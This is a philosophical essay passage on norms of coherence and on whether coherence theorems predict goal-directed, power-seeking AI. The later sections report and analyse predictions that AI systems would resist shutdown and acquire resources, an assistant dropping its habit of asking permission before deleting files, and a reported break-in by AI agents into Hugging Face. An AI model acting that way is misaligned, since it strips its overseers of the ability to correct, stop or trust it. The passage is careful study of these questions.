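But treating agency as a matter of degree weakens the second step of the argument. Even if you can't avoid being an agent to some degree, you can avoid being a perfectly unified one, as everybody does. The only inescapable norm would then require you to be coherent enough to act at all. Mr. S. meets that norm, since he can compare salaries, accept a post and turn up for work. To show that he ought to be more coherent, we would need a reason to think that more unity is better for him. The owner of a leaking house has such a reason to mend the roof, but only because she wants to stay dry.

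Another solution is that being an agent means being subject to the norm, whether or not one meets it. On Korsgaard's view, as Garnett puts it in a review of *Self-Constitution*, anyone who is trying to act is thereby trying to conform to the principles of practical reason, and can fail. Ferrero likewise says that only a *systematic* failure to be guided by the norms amounts to a loss of agency. Pauer-Studer gives the example of a chess player who moves a pawn in the wrong direction. Her opponent will correct her the first time, but if she keeps doing it, he will eventually conclude that she has given up playing chess.

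This explains how an agent can break a norm. The woman with the bad tooth may really intend to see a dentist, because she usually takes the means to her ends, and if we reminded her, she would probably phone or admit that she had changed her mind. But we need separate evidence that agents are subject to each norm. Unlike chess players, who agree on the rules before they start, Mr. S. has not agreed to have transitive preferences, and he may just shrug if we point out that his preferences run in a circle.

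Pauer-Studer's own proposal shows how hard it is to keep both steps of the argument. She treats the categorical imperative as a rule of the practice of morality, not of agency as such. This means a person can do wrong and remain an agent, but also that agency alone does not commit anyone to morality.

### Why be an agent?

In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch raised a different objection. Suppose Korsgaard is right that nobody counts as an agent without aiming at self-constitution. Enoch imagines someone who replies, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent", where a shmagent is very similar to an agent but lacks that aim. He argues that we can ask why we should be agents rather than shmagents, just as we can ask a friend who proposes chess why we should play it rather than a similar game with other rules. If we need a reason to be agents, the norms of agency can't provide it, because they bind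 only those who already have such a reason.

The usual reply is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Ferrero argues that every other activity is an exercise of agency, and so is giving one up or switching to another. He adds that when we ask whether we have reason to be agents, we are weighing reasons, which is what agents do. People can stop being agents by falling asleep or dying, even on purpose, but they are still acting as agents while they decide whether to do so. There could also be creatures with no interest in reasons, but if one happened to make the sounds of Enoch's shmagent, it would challenge constitutivism no more than a parrot that had learned the same words.

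Enoch answered that even if nobody can leave the game of agency, one can still play it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest". Ferrero doubts that this makes sense. A person can go through the motions of chess at gunpoint without trying to win, but that person is pretending to play. Pretending is something agents do on purpose, so someone who pretended to be an agent would be one.

Enoch also objected that this strategy shows at most that the sceptic cannot exist, not that the sceptic is wrong. Ferrero accepts that the strategy disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting him. He also grants that if we ask, as agents, whether we have a reason to be agents, we might not find one. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that this would not matter, because the nature of agency could still give agents reasons to act.

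Ferrero's reply works against someone who rejects agency as a whole, but not against someone who rejects one particular norm. Mr. S. could say that he is happy to weigh reasons and take the means to his ends, but sees no point in making his preferences transitive. That would not make him a shmagent or a pretender. Ferrero's argument relies only on a very general idea of agency as the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them, and he leaves open which particular norms follow from it. If transitivity doesn't follow, Mr. S. can reject it without trying to step outside agency.

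Leffler has revived Enoch's objection in two forms, aimed specifically at norms of coherence. In one, he imagines Martians who have never had intentions like ours. Pairs of beliefs and desires cause their movements directly. They are intelligent and can deliberate, and neglecting the means to their ends seems to be a failing in them too. But if the norm of taking the means to one's ends holds because of what an intention is, it does not apply to them. We could say a similar norm applies to them for another reason. Leffler finds this reply clumsy because we might need a new explanation for every kind of mind, but it isn't obviously wrong.

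His other form addresses constitutivists who say that we should be agents because agency is valuable. Planning helps us coordinate with other people and govern our own lives. But we would get nearly all of these benefits by following the rule "take the means to your ends, except at 2:00 a.m. on Tuesdays". If a burglar threatened to kill your family unless you became incoherent, you would do better to be incoherent. This case shows that we can't explain the norm's authority by saying that following it is always worth it. It doesn't show that the norm fails to apply, since you would still be incoherent. Leffler allows that norms of coherence might still bind most human beings if we give up the claim that they bind every possible agent.

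Swanepoel (2019), in *What it Takes to Successfully Ground Rationality Norms in a Constitutive Account*, agrees with Enoch that Korsgaard and Velleman fail to explain why we should care about being agents. She responds by treating agency as something we choose and keep choosing. This replaces the second step of the original argument with a commitment of our own.

### Kolodny's doubt, and how to state the requirement

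In "Why Be Rational?" (2005) and later work, Niko Kolodny questioned whether there is any reason to be coherent as such. If you have good reason to make an omelette, you also have good reason to crack some eggs, and if you respond to your reasons you will intend to do both. If you have no good reason to make an omelette, you will probably intend neither. Either way your intentions will be coherent, but only as a by-product of responding to your reasons. As Lee (2020) explains in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, Kolodny thinks that this coherence misleads us into believing in a separate requirement to be coherent. He accepts that rationality requires us to hold attitudes in line with our own beliefs about what we have reason to believe or do, but he denies that we always have reason to comply.

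Part of the trouble may lie in how we state the requirement. Suppose a man intends to burn down his neighbour's shed and believes that he can do so only if he buys petrol. We could state the requirement of means-end coherence in two ways:

- *Narrow scope*: if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, rationality requires you to intend the means.
- *Wide scope*: rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you intend the means.

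On the narrow reading, rationality requires the man to intend to buy petrol. On the wide reading, it rules out only the combination of intending to burn the shed, believing he needs petrol and not intending to buy any, so he can also comply by giving up his plan. The wide reading is more plausible, though it also lets him comply by persuading himself, against all the evidence, that he doesn't need petrol.

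Transitivity makes sense only with wide scope, as we can see by applying the narrow reading to Mr. S.'s three preferences.

| Two of his preferences | What narrow scope would require | What he now prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Full over associate, associate over assistant | Full over assistant | Assistant over full |
| Associate over assistant, assistant over full | Associate over full | Full over associate |
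| Assistant over full, full over associate | Assistant over associate | Associate over assistant |

If he did everything in the middle column, he would reverse all three preferences and have a circle running the other way. With wide scope, transitivity forbids only holding all three together, so he can comply by reversing any one of them.

Wide scope does not remove Kolodny's doubt, however. The man with the grudge can become coherent by buying petrol, and that is no improvement. He has a strong reason to give up his plan, but that reason is the harm to his neighbour's shed rather than his incoherence.

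John Brunero has suggested a better explanation of what is wrong with incoherence, which Leffler describes. Suppose you intend to take the train to Charleston and believe that you'll take it only if you intend to buy a ticket, but you don't intend to buy one. If your belief is true, you won't take the train, so either your belief is false or your intention will fail. Beliefs aim at truth and intentions aim at getting things done, so at least one of the two must fail by its own standard. This shows that something has gone wrong, but not which attitude you should change. It does not by itself show that you have reason to change anything, since your plan may be one that ought to fail.

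### Norms or descriptions?

Lee agrees with Korsgaard that a norm has to be breakable, but concludes that the requirements of coherence describe how beliefs and intentions work and are not norms.

Suppose a man says that he intends to visit a friend at three, that he can only get there by cab, and that he does not intend to take one because cabs are too expensive. Asked whether he has given up on the visit, he says, "Of course not." We would probably think that he was joking, or that he did not really intend to go. Lee argues that when all of these attitudes are active in someone's thinking at the same time, they *cannot* be incoherent, because we would not count them as beliefs and intentions if they were. We would have understood the man if he had said only that he *wanted* to visit his friend.

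People can be incoherent when some of their attitudes are inactive. Suppose you decide at midnight to make an omelette for breakfast, knowing you will have to crack eggs. In the morning you discover an urgent deadline and work until noon without thinking about breakfast. You still have last night's intention, in the sense that you would act on it if it came to mind, but you have not formed an intention to crack eggs. Lee thinks nobody could fairly criticise you for this. A requirement of rationality has no exceptions, and calling someone irrational is always a criticism, so one blameless case shows that the requirement doesn't apply to inactive attitudes. It applies only when all the attitudes are active, and then nobody can break it.

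One can resist this with another of Lee's examples. You are listening to loud music through headphones and don't notice a child drowning in the lake outside. Lee supposes that you have violated a duty to notice, but are not to blame. We could likewise keep the requirement in the omelette case and say that someone can violate it without being to blame. Lee answers that calling someone irrational criticises them personally, rather than just saying that they fell short of a standard. He accepts that his argument depends on this understanding of irrationality, and that on a more idealised one we could be irrational without being open to criticism. Requirements of coherence would then still apply to us as standards. But a standard that busy people fail to meet through no fault of their own so far applies to them only in the way that etiquette applies to the guest with the peas.

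### From means and ends to preferences

Suppose Mr. S. decides to take the full professorship and has to send a letter of acceptance. The hypothetical imperative requires him to send it, but doesn't forbid him to hire an expensive courier when a stamp would do. To call the courier wasteful, we have to consider what else he could do with the money. Korsgaard argues that efficiency and caution about risk both depend on a separate requirement to balance our projects against each other. Expected utility theory is largely about how to balance them, so an argument for taking the means to our ends does little to establish the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

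Korsgaard also holds that a person can really will something without aiming to maximise the satisfaction of her desires. The axioms do not tell us to aim at satisfaction, since a person can prefer things for any reason. But defending them in Korsgaard's way would require showing that balancing in one particular way is part of what it is to will, and that does not follow from the hypothetical imperative.

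There is some basis for arguing that agency requires transitive preferences. If Mr. S. accepted the full professorship, resigned to become an assistant professor, and then resigned again, he would keep abandoning his ends before he achieved them. We might then doubt that he had really willed any of them. But this argument concerns his actions, not his preferences. If he signs one contract and sticks to it, he has willed an end and taken the means, even if he still prefers another post.

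Lee notes that Alex Worsnip has extended the point about the cab to circular preferences. Worsnip counts a set of attitudes as incoherent if, by their nature, anyone who holds them all and is fully aware of doing so is disposed to give up at least one. Whether this fits Mr. S. depends on what we mean by preference. If preferring a post means wanting it more, his case is like that of the man who wants to see his friend and doesn't want to pay for a cab. We can understand him even if he has all three preferences in mind, because he can explain each by rank or salary. If preferring a post means having settled that it is better overall, his case is more like intending to visit and refusing to take the cab, and we would expect him to reconsider.

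Brunero's explanation supports the same conclusion. If a preference is a judgement about which post is better, and "better than" is transitive, at least one of Mr. S.'s three judgements must be false. If a preference is only a liking, it isn't clear that anything is wrong with any of the three. The case for transitivity is therefore fairly strong for settled judgements and weak for likings. Velleman's aim of self-understanding gives Mr. S. some reason to get rid of a circle of preferences that puzzles him, but no reason to get rid of one he can explain.

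Completeness is much harder to defend in these ways. A person with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album can still decide to keep the album and take every means necessary to keep it. If she says that she doesn't prefer either, even with a dollar added to one of them, nobody will suspect her of joking. Nor does a gap guarantee that any of her attitudes will fail, because the absence of a preference can't be false. If she violates the means-end requirement, she can comply by giving up an intention, but she can close a gap only by forming a new attitude. Completeness would therefore require her to take a view on every pair of options, including pairs she will never face. Lee mentions that many philosophers reject the parallel demand that we believe everything that follows from our beliefs, because it is too much for minds like ours.

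The case for treating independence as part of being an agent is little stronger. Someone who makes the Allais choices can hold both preferences in mind, explain them and act effectively on each. We may think she is mistaken, but we understand her, and she understands herself. Korsgaard, Leffler and Lee do not argue that completeness, continuity or independence is part of being an agent. The most familiar arguments that an agent ought to satisfy these axioms appeal instead to the losses that agents will suffer if they violate them.

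## 2007 to 2026: the theorems in the debate about advanced AI

Mr. S. can ignore us when we tell him that his preferences are circular. Some AI researchers think that a sufficiently capable machine would get rid of circular preferences, because keeping them would make it lose things it wants. They are predicting that the machine will be coherent, not arguing that it ought to be. Many of them also predict that it will act like an agent with goals of its own.

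### The argument from waste

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2007 and 2008. His example was someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time on taxi rides. According to Rohin Shah's summary in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Omohundro concluded that an AI system with goals will want to be rational, so it will condense its goals into a utility function and maximise it. He also concluded that the system will guard this function against changes, because a system with a different function would pursue something else.

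Omohundro illustrated the danger with a chess-playing robot, which he expected to resist being switched off and to look for more resources, since both would help it win. Dedicated chess programs such as Leela now play far better than any person, but they don't shut down other programs on the same computer to free up processing power. They choose only among chess moves and evaluate only chess positions. So the prediction applies only to systems that can represent and affect the world beyond the board.

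Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, developed the argument in his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that a machine much cleverer than us could presumably spot any waste of resources that we could, so it would look coherent to us even if it had flaws we could not see. Shah notes that the machine might leave some flaws alone because they were not worth fixing, in which case we should expect only that we can't exploit them. Yudkowsky has also allowed that a powerful system might not look coherent at all if someone made it by running a fixed set of algorithms on enormous computing power and prevented it from improving itself.

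In outline, the argument is:

1. An agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI system will not pursue dominated strategies, or at least none that we could notice.
3. So we will be able to describe it as maximising expected utility.

According to *There are no coherence theorems*, people who argue this way typically add that such systems will probably appear goal-directed, acquire power and resources, and resist shutdown. That essay rejects the first step, mainly because of completeness. Shah objects to the added predictions, and that objection would stand even if all three steps were correct.

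### Robert's budget

Yudkowsky's main illustration comes from an experiment published in 2000. The experimenters told people about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on the hospital's other needs. Most of them were angry with Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a list of options that includes these:

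| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| A liver for Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |

Suppose that Robert cares only about how many lives he saves. If he buys the liver and turns down ten dialysis machines at the listed price, he saves 1 life with money that could have saved 30. Whenever he funds a more expensive way of saving lives and rejects a cheaper one, he could save more people by moving the money. So if he saves as many lives as he can, he must be accepting options below some price per life and rejecting those above it. We can describe him as putting a consistent price on a life, although he may find the idea offensive.

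This holds only if the options are small compared with the budget. If Robert has $4 million left, he can't pay $5 million to save 15 people. He may spend it on saving 8, at $500,000 each, even though saving the 15 would have cost only about $333,000 each.

Yudkowsky notes that the argument does not show that Robert has a price in mind. If he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, and nothing on the list falls in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. The argument also doesn't show that he should save as many lives as possible. If he values one child as much as five grandparents, he could sensibly save fewer people in order to save more children.

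Even then, his choices can conflict. Suppose he moves money to save 2 children instead of 8 old people, and then twice moves money to save 2 old people instead of 1 child. He now saves the same number of children and 4 fewer old people than if he had left the money where it was. No relative value of young and old lives fits all three decisions.

Yudkowsky says in a footnote that these demonstrations are not really coherence theorems, but intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist. They also assume that Robert wants to save lives and doesn't mind how he spends the money. If he cared which department received it, or wanted to keep a promise to Johnny's parents, the same spending might make sense.

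### The robot that only twitches

Shah argues that without this kind of information, we could describe a machine as maximising expected utility whatever it did.

Let a history $h$ be a complete record of what a system observes and does over some period. A *policy* $\pi$ specifies what the system will do next, given everything it has observed and done so far. For any policy, we can define a utility function

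$$U_\pi(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ prescribes,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The expected utility of following some policy $\rho$ is then just the probability that $\rho$ produces a history in which every action agrees with $\pi$:

$$EU(\rho)=1\times P_\rho(\text{every action agrees with }\pi).$$

The probability can't be higher than 1, and following $\pi$ makes it exactly 1, so a system that follows $\pi$ maximises expected utility, whatever $\pi$ is and however uncertain its surroundings are.

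Shah's own utility function gives the system one unit for each step at which it follows the policy. This function needs a correction if an action can end the run early. Suppose a run can last 10 steps, and a robot's policy is to walk into a pit at step 3, which ends the run. Following the policy earns 3 units. Stepping around the pit and following the policy at the other nine steps would earn 9, so walking into the pit does not maximize the function. The correction is to give the robot nothing after its first departure from the policy, so that avoiding the pit earns only 2. $U_\pi$ does not need this correction, because it scores the whole history at once.

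Shah applies the construction to a robot that constantly twitches, which could be a motor connected to a source of random numbers, with no sensors or plans. We can give utility 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else. If it breaks down after an hour, we can give utility 1 to breaking down at that moment, just as we could rewrite the rock's utility function when it rolled downhill. Nobody can exploit the robot either, because it has nothing it would rather keep.

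By contrast, a robot that was trying to twitch as many times as possible would have a reason to avoid breaking down, and perhaps to collect spare parts. Both robots maximise a utility function, but only the second has a goal in the ordinary sense.

Shah argues that the same problem arises for intelligent machines as for the stupid twitching robot, because a system might contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build machines, not a consequence of the theorems. He thinks people are likely to build systems with goals, but he objects to inferring the goals from intelligence and coherence alone.

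The theorems offer little support for that inference in a world without chance. A machine in such a world can know exactly what each action will lead to, so it never has to compare lotteries. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms then require little more than transitivity, which means ranking A above C whenever it ranks A above B and B above C. If advanced AI would be dangerous in our world, it would presumably also be dangerous in that one, and it would be odd if the danger followed simply from transitivity.

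We can fit a utility function to any system, including the rock and the thermostat, so being able to fit one does not distinguish agents from other things.

### States and histories

Shah's construction depends on treating whole histories as outcomes. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, illustrated the consequences in 2019 with a version of Omohundro's traveller. She pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world, meaning where she is and how much money she has, she has spent $150 to end up where she began. If outcomes are histories, she may prefer a round trip to staying at home, and we have no evidence that she is incoherent.

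Broome and Dreier had made the general point about individuation in the 1990s. In the argument about AI, if outcomes are histories, the conclusion that a machine will maximise expected utility is true but empty. If they are states, the conclusion has content, but we have to assume that the machine cares only about states. Shah sees no reason to assume this, and he adds that a utility function over states can't capture everything we care about. For example, two patients might end up equally healthy, one after giving consent and the other after a doctor lied to him. We could include the patients' memories and the hospital's records in the state, but if we include everything that has happened, the state is a history.

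How we distinguish outcomes also affects whether we should expect a machine to seek power. Imagine a robot that chooses between two doors and then presses one of three buttons. The left door leads to the same room whichever button the robot presses, while behind the right door each button leads to a different room. Suppose we know nothing about the robot's utilities, and treat them as random numbers drawn separately for each outcome.

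- If the outcomes are rooms, there are four, and three of them are behind the right door. The best room is behind the right door with probability 3/4.
- If the outcomes are histories, which include the button pressed, there are three behind each door. The best history is behind the right door with probability 1/2.

A robot that cares about rooms will therefore probably choose the door that leaves it more options, but a robot that cares about histories has no such tendency. Alex Turner has proved much more general results about agents that care about states. When utilities for states are random and the agent is far-sighted enough, the best policies tend to steer towards parts of the future from which more final states can be reached. Some utility functions still make it best to twitch or do nothing, but they are unusual.

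Yudkowsky addresses the question of outcomes himself when he discusses the Allais choices. In his version, a switch is set to A, a certain $1 million, and you can pay a penny to set it to B, a 90% chance of $5 million. A coin toss in one minute will decide whether you play. Before the toss, you prefer B, so you pay a penny to switch. If the toss lets you play, you then prefer A, so you pay another penny to switch back. You have spent two cents, and the switch is set to A again.

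You could say that you value the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky grants that you might, but thinks that a minute's comfort is an unwise reason to give up a good chance of another $4 million. That may be good advice, but like Broome's requirements of indifference, it is a judgement about which differences between outcomes should matter, and it doesn't follow from the axioms.

### Goals assumed at the start

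Several commenters on Shah's post thought he had refuted a claim nobody had made. As they understood Yudkowsky, we can use the theorems to work out how to model a system if it has goals, but not to determine which systems have goals. This reading fits the example of Robert, which begins with him wanting to save lives. It also fits Omohundro, who wrote that by calling a system an artificial intelligence "we mean that it has goals which it tries to accomplish".

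Shah thinks that the argument works if we assume that a machine cares about things and that these things are fairly simple. But he says that this assumes goal-directedness from the start, and that we still need a reason to think the machines people build will have it. He made the point because readers of Yudkowsky's essay came away believing they had a mathematical reason to think so.

A 2019 reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, tries to recover a connection between coherence and goals. It agrees that every object maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the object actually causes and 0 to everything else. But it argues that if it is a *good idea* for you to model something as maximising expected utility, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. This is close to Dennett's view. Modelling a chess program as trying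 to win is useful because it replaces a very long list of moves. For a robot that makes one of two twitches at each of 20 steps, we would have to list the twitches before we could say which sequence gets utility 1, so the utility function would add nothing to the list.

On this account, Dennett's test replaces the theorems as the way to identify an agent. Something counts as an agent if attributing goals to it helps us predict it.

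Another critic argued that the theorems do have content for real systems, because resources are limited almost everywhere. A bacterium searching for food, for example, has limited energy. If we assume that it benefits from food and not from swimming itself, we can predict that it won't take a long route when a short one is available. If that prediction turned out to be wrong, we would learn something about the bacterium or how it evolved. The critic added that a utility function over histories works less well if we also specify what a system would do in circumstances that never arise. Shah agreed that such information makes the description less empty, but the argument he was attacking starts only from the claim that a machine is intelligent, which doesn't include this information.

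A policy specifies what a system would do after every possible history, including those that never occur, and $U_\pi$ fits all of it. So no list of counterfactual actions can rule out $U_\pi$. Such a list becomes useful when the system could reach the same outcome by different routes and we do not let its utility depend on the route.

Of the two robots, one merely twitches and the other is trying to twitch as often as possible. On an ordinary day we could not tell them apart, but they would behave differently if the battery ran low and a chair blocked the way to the charger. The first would keep twitching until its battery died, while the second would go round the chair, push it aside, or wait by the door for someone to move it. If the only outcome we count is the total number of twitches, one short utility function explains everything the second robot would do, but not what the first would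 do. The difference between the robots is real, but we needed an assumption about which outcomes count to express it in terms of utility.

### Would a system become more coherent?

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, but argues that the coherence arguments still matter because they give systems a reason to change. As she reconstructs the original reasoning, whatever you care about, you do best by giving things consistent values and maximising the expected sum of those values. A system that cares about something and notices that it keeps spending resources only to end up where it started therefore has a reason to correct itself. Its makers have a reason to prefer a less wasteful system, and less wasteful rivals may outcompete it.

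This is a claim about how systems tend to change, so the twitching robot is not a counterexample. The robot loses nothing by twitching, so it would be under no pressure to change. Grace says that the force probably doesn't exist for systems with no goals at all. She leaves open whether it becomes substantial as soon as a system is slightly goal-directed, or only when the system is already close to maximally goal-directed. Shah broadly agreed, and said that the weak step was from being intelligent to being even slightly goal-directed.

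Self-correction is also harder to justify by a system's own preferences than it may seem. Whichever post Mr. S. settles on, he now prefers another, so his ranking of the posts does not favour any of the three ways of breaking his circle. He has a reason to break it because he also wants to keep his money, and any of the three would stop him paying for swaps. A system can use its more settled preferences to correct the others, but one whose preferences were incoherent throughout would have no more reason to become coherent than to become less so.

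People seem to become more coherent when they have the chance. The circular preferences in Davidson and Carlsmith's experiment disappeared even though nobody was running a money pump. This gives Grace some support, but the subjects were people choosing repeatedly among a few options, and we can't infer from this how an AI system would revise itself.

Becoming coherent is also not the same as becoming goal-directed. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an overview from AI Impacts, the group that published Grace's essay, distinguishes the two. One commenter suggested that in a partly goal-directed system, the goal-directed part will tend to purge everything else. For example, suppose an assistant program aims to finish tasks quickly but has a habit of asking permission before it deletes a file. The habit slows the assistant down, so a process that improved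 its speed might remove the habit, and the assistant would have no reason to resist unless it cared about asking first. If it did care, it could keep asking and still be coherent, despite finishing more slowly. Shah thought the commenter's suggestion plausible, but said that proving it would require some assumption about the rest of the system.

### The argument from training

In 2026 Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Shah's post, saying it completely missed how the argument works. A trader could in theory run a money pump on an AI system with circular preferences, but in practice engineers train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. If the score depends on later outcomes, a strategy that runs in circles will usually score worse, and training will weaken it. Natural selection has done something similar to animals, which in daily life mostly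 behave as if they rank what they want.

On this view, a system could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories in which it trades in circles, as Shah's argument allows, but training in almost any environment would remove that preference. Yudkowsky cited the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, an attack that the evaluator METR investigated. He argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

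Another commenter replied that this argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the system. The second is that a highly competent system of this kind will behave in the ways that worry people, such as acquiring resources. Training may well make the first part true, and this commenter expected future systems to care mostly about outcomes. But coherence theorems give no reason to expect that developers will keep training systems on long tasks with scored results. Someone else objected that "coherence arguments" is the best available name for the whole family, including arguments from training.

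To show what the first part contributes, the commenter imagined a school class with a pretend stock market. The pupils don't care how much play money they finish with, but they love making a share price hit 69 or 666, so they constantly pass up obvious profits. A critic answered that those pupils would soon run out of money, and that anyone who traded coherently would then dominate the market. This is Grace's point about competition. But the argument works only if some pupils want the money, or if running out of it stops the others from playing, which it wouldn't if the teacher handed out more every morning.

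Yudkowsky's argument gives good reason to expect less waste of the kinds that training penalises, but weaker reason to expect a system to care only about outcomes. If every program that passes its tests earns full marks in training, the scoring won't remove a preference for writing programs in a particular order, provided that the order doesn't make them fail more often. A system can also succeed without being coherent throughout. Leela plays chess above human level, yet it values some positions very differently when the board is rotated or reflected. A successful attack on another company's computers shows that the agents could steer towards a result through many steps. This is good evidence of goal-directedness, but it comes from their behaviour, not from a theorem.

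## 2019 to 2024: does avoiding sure losses require coherence, and is that a reason for it?

Shah's objection did not affect the first step of the argument about advanced AI, which says that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can describe it as maximising expected utility. Between 2019 and 2024, several philosophers and AI researchers examined this claim closely, and most concentrated on completeness, the axiom that rules out preferential gaps.

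The game theorist Robert Aumann had already called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory in 1962, in a passage that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes. Hard choices are one reason for doubt. *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) gives the example of deciding between invasive chemotherapy that is unlikely to work and a comfortable death in a hospice. A patient may have no preference between the two, and may still have none after learning that the hospice has a slightly nicer garden than they had thought.

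### The egg and the album

Suppose a collector owns a Fabergé egg, and a dealer has her long-lost wedding album. Call the egg A and the album B, and let A− be the egg with a dollar less. She prefers A to A− because she would have more money. But she has a preferential gap between A and B. She prefers neither, and a dollar is too little to change that, so she has no preference between A− and B either.

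The dealer tells her in advance that he will make two offers:

| Step | Offer | Her preference | What her preferences allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the egg for the album | None | Swapping, or keeping the egg |
| 2 | Swap the album for the egg, for a fee of a dollar | None | Swapping, or keeping the album |

If she accepts both offers, she ends up with A− when she could have kept A. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, credits this pump to Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997. Gustafsson used it in 2022 in his argument for completeness. If the collector were indifferent between the egg and the album, she would prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so she would refuse the second offer.

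Mr. S. prefers each new post to the one he holds, so his preferences require every swap. The collector's preferences allow the loss at step 2, but she could also keep the album without going against them. Philosophers call a pump like hers non-forcing.

Gustafsson tries to show that an agent with a gap is forced to lose, not merely permitted to. As Thornley reports the argument, it starts from the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. By step 2 the collector can no longer have the egg without the fee, so it is rational for her to take A−. But it is irrational to accept both offers, and any irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. Since the second choice is rational, the first must be irrational. Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent must keep A whenever the only alternative is to go on to a choice between A−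 and B. This requirement lets him build a longer pump in which an agent with a gap has to lose.

One reader of Thornley's essay found Gustafsson's requirement hard to believe. Suppose you have no preference between apples and bananas. You can take a good banana now, or wait and choose between an apple and a slightly bruised banana. The requirement implies that you must take the good banana, in case you later pick the bruised one. But you could wait and pick the apple, which you don't regard as any worse than the good banana.

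### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley rejects the principle that only the future matters. The collector can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she swaps the egg (A) for the album at step 1, she has turned down A, so at step 2 she refuses A−, which she likes less than A, and keeps the album.

Thornley argues that the policy never makes her choose against her own preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can work out what she would do at each. Suppose she turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the policy rules out Y and she must take Z. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But since she prefers X to Y, she would then also prefer X to Z. Knowing that both options were worse than X, she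 would not have turned X down.

The policy needs an exception for luck. Suppose you turn down $50 in favour of a coin toss that pays $200 or nothing, and you lose. If someone then offers you $49, the policy as stated would make you refuse, because $49 is worse than the $50 you turned down. When a reader raised a case like this, Thornley restricted the policy to situations where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

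An older proposal avoids the dealer's pump but can miss an available gain. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth considered agents that trade only for something they strictly prefer to what they have. Such a collector would keep her egg throughout. But if the dealer planned to trade her the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, she would refuse the first trade and miss the dollar.

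In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen gives a rule that handles both cases. It builds on a rule for choosing with incomplete preferences that Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first discards every option that is worse than some other option. If it is indifferent between a remaining option and a discarded one, it discards the remaining one too. Petersen applies the rule to whole plans and adds that, at each later choice, the agent must also avoid plans that were worse than some alternative at an earlier choice.

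Before the dealer makes any offers, the collector has three plans: keep the egg, swap once, or swap twice. Swapping twice leads to A−, which is worse than keeping the egg, so she discards that plan and may follow either of the others. If the second offer were the egg plus a dollar, she would discard the plan of keeping the egg, because swapping twice would be better.

Petersen proved that an agent that follows this rule and knows what choices it may face never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result covers plans that involve chance events. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as no cycle of preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference. An agent that doesn't know which offers are coming can still end up with less than it might have had, but so can an agent with complete preferences.

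So some agents can avoid dominated strategies even though we can't describe them as maximising expected utility. This refutes the first step of the argument as stated. But the policy has a drawback, because what the agent does now depends on what it turned down before. Two collectors with identical preferences may both hold the album and be offered the egg for a dollar. The one who used to own the egg must refuse, while the one who inherited the album may accept.

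A critic of Thornley's essay argued that each choice the collector makes restricts her later ones, so after enough choices she might look to an observer as if her preferences were complete. Thornley agreed that this would happen after a sufficiently wide variety of choices, but pointed out that it might take a very long time, or never happen. Petersen showed that the restriction also has a limit. Suppose we can sort the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Then at least one option from each class always remains open to the agent, however many choices it makes.

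Wentworth was not satisfied because, as he understood Petersen's rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen's article had already discussed a similar worry, using the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it picked its direction arbitrarily. In reply to Wentworth, Petersen added that an agent with a gap in its preferences may choose differently when it faces the same options again, so we can't infer a preference from its first choice.

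The disagreement matters in practice because Thornley has proposed building AI systems with preferential gaps between being shut down earlier and being shut down later. He hopes such systems would have no reason to use resources to prevent or cause their own shutdown. Petersen cares about which plans the agent regarded as acceptable at the outset, since those show where it has no preference. Wentworth worries about what the system does after choosing, because a system that had settled on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might then stop people from pressing it. Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions meant to prevent this.

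### What counts as a coherence theorem?

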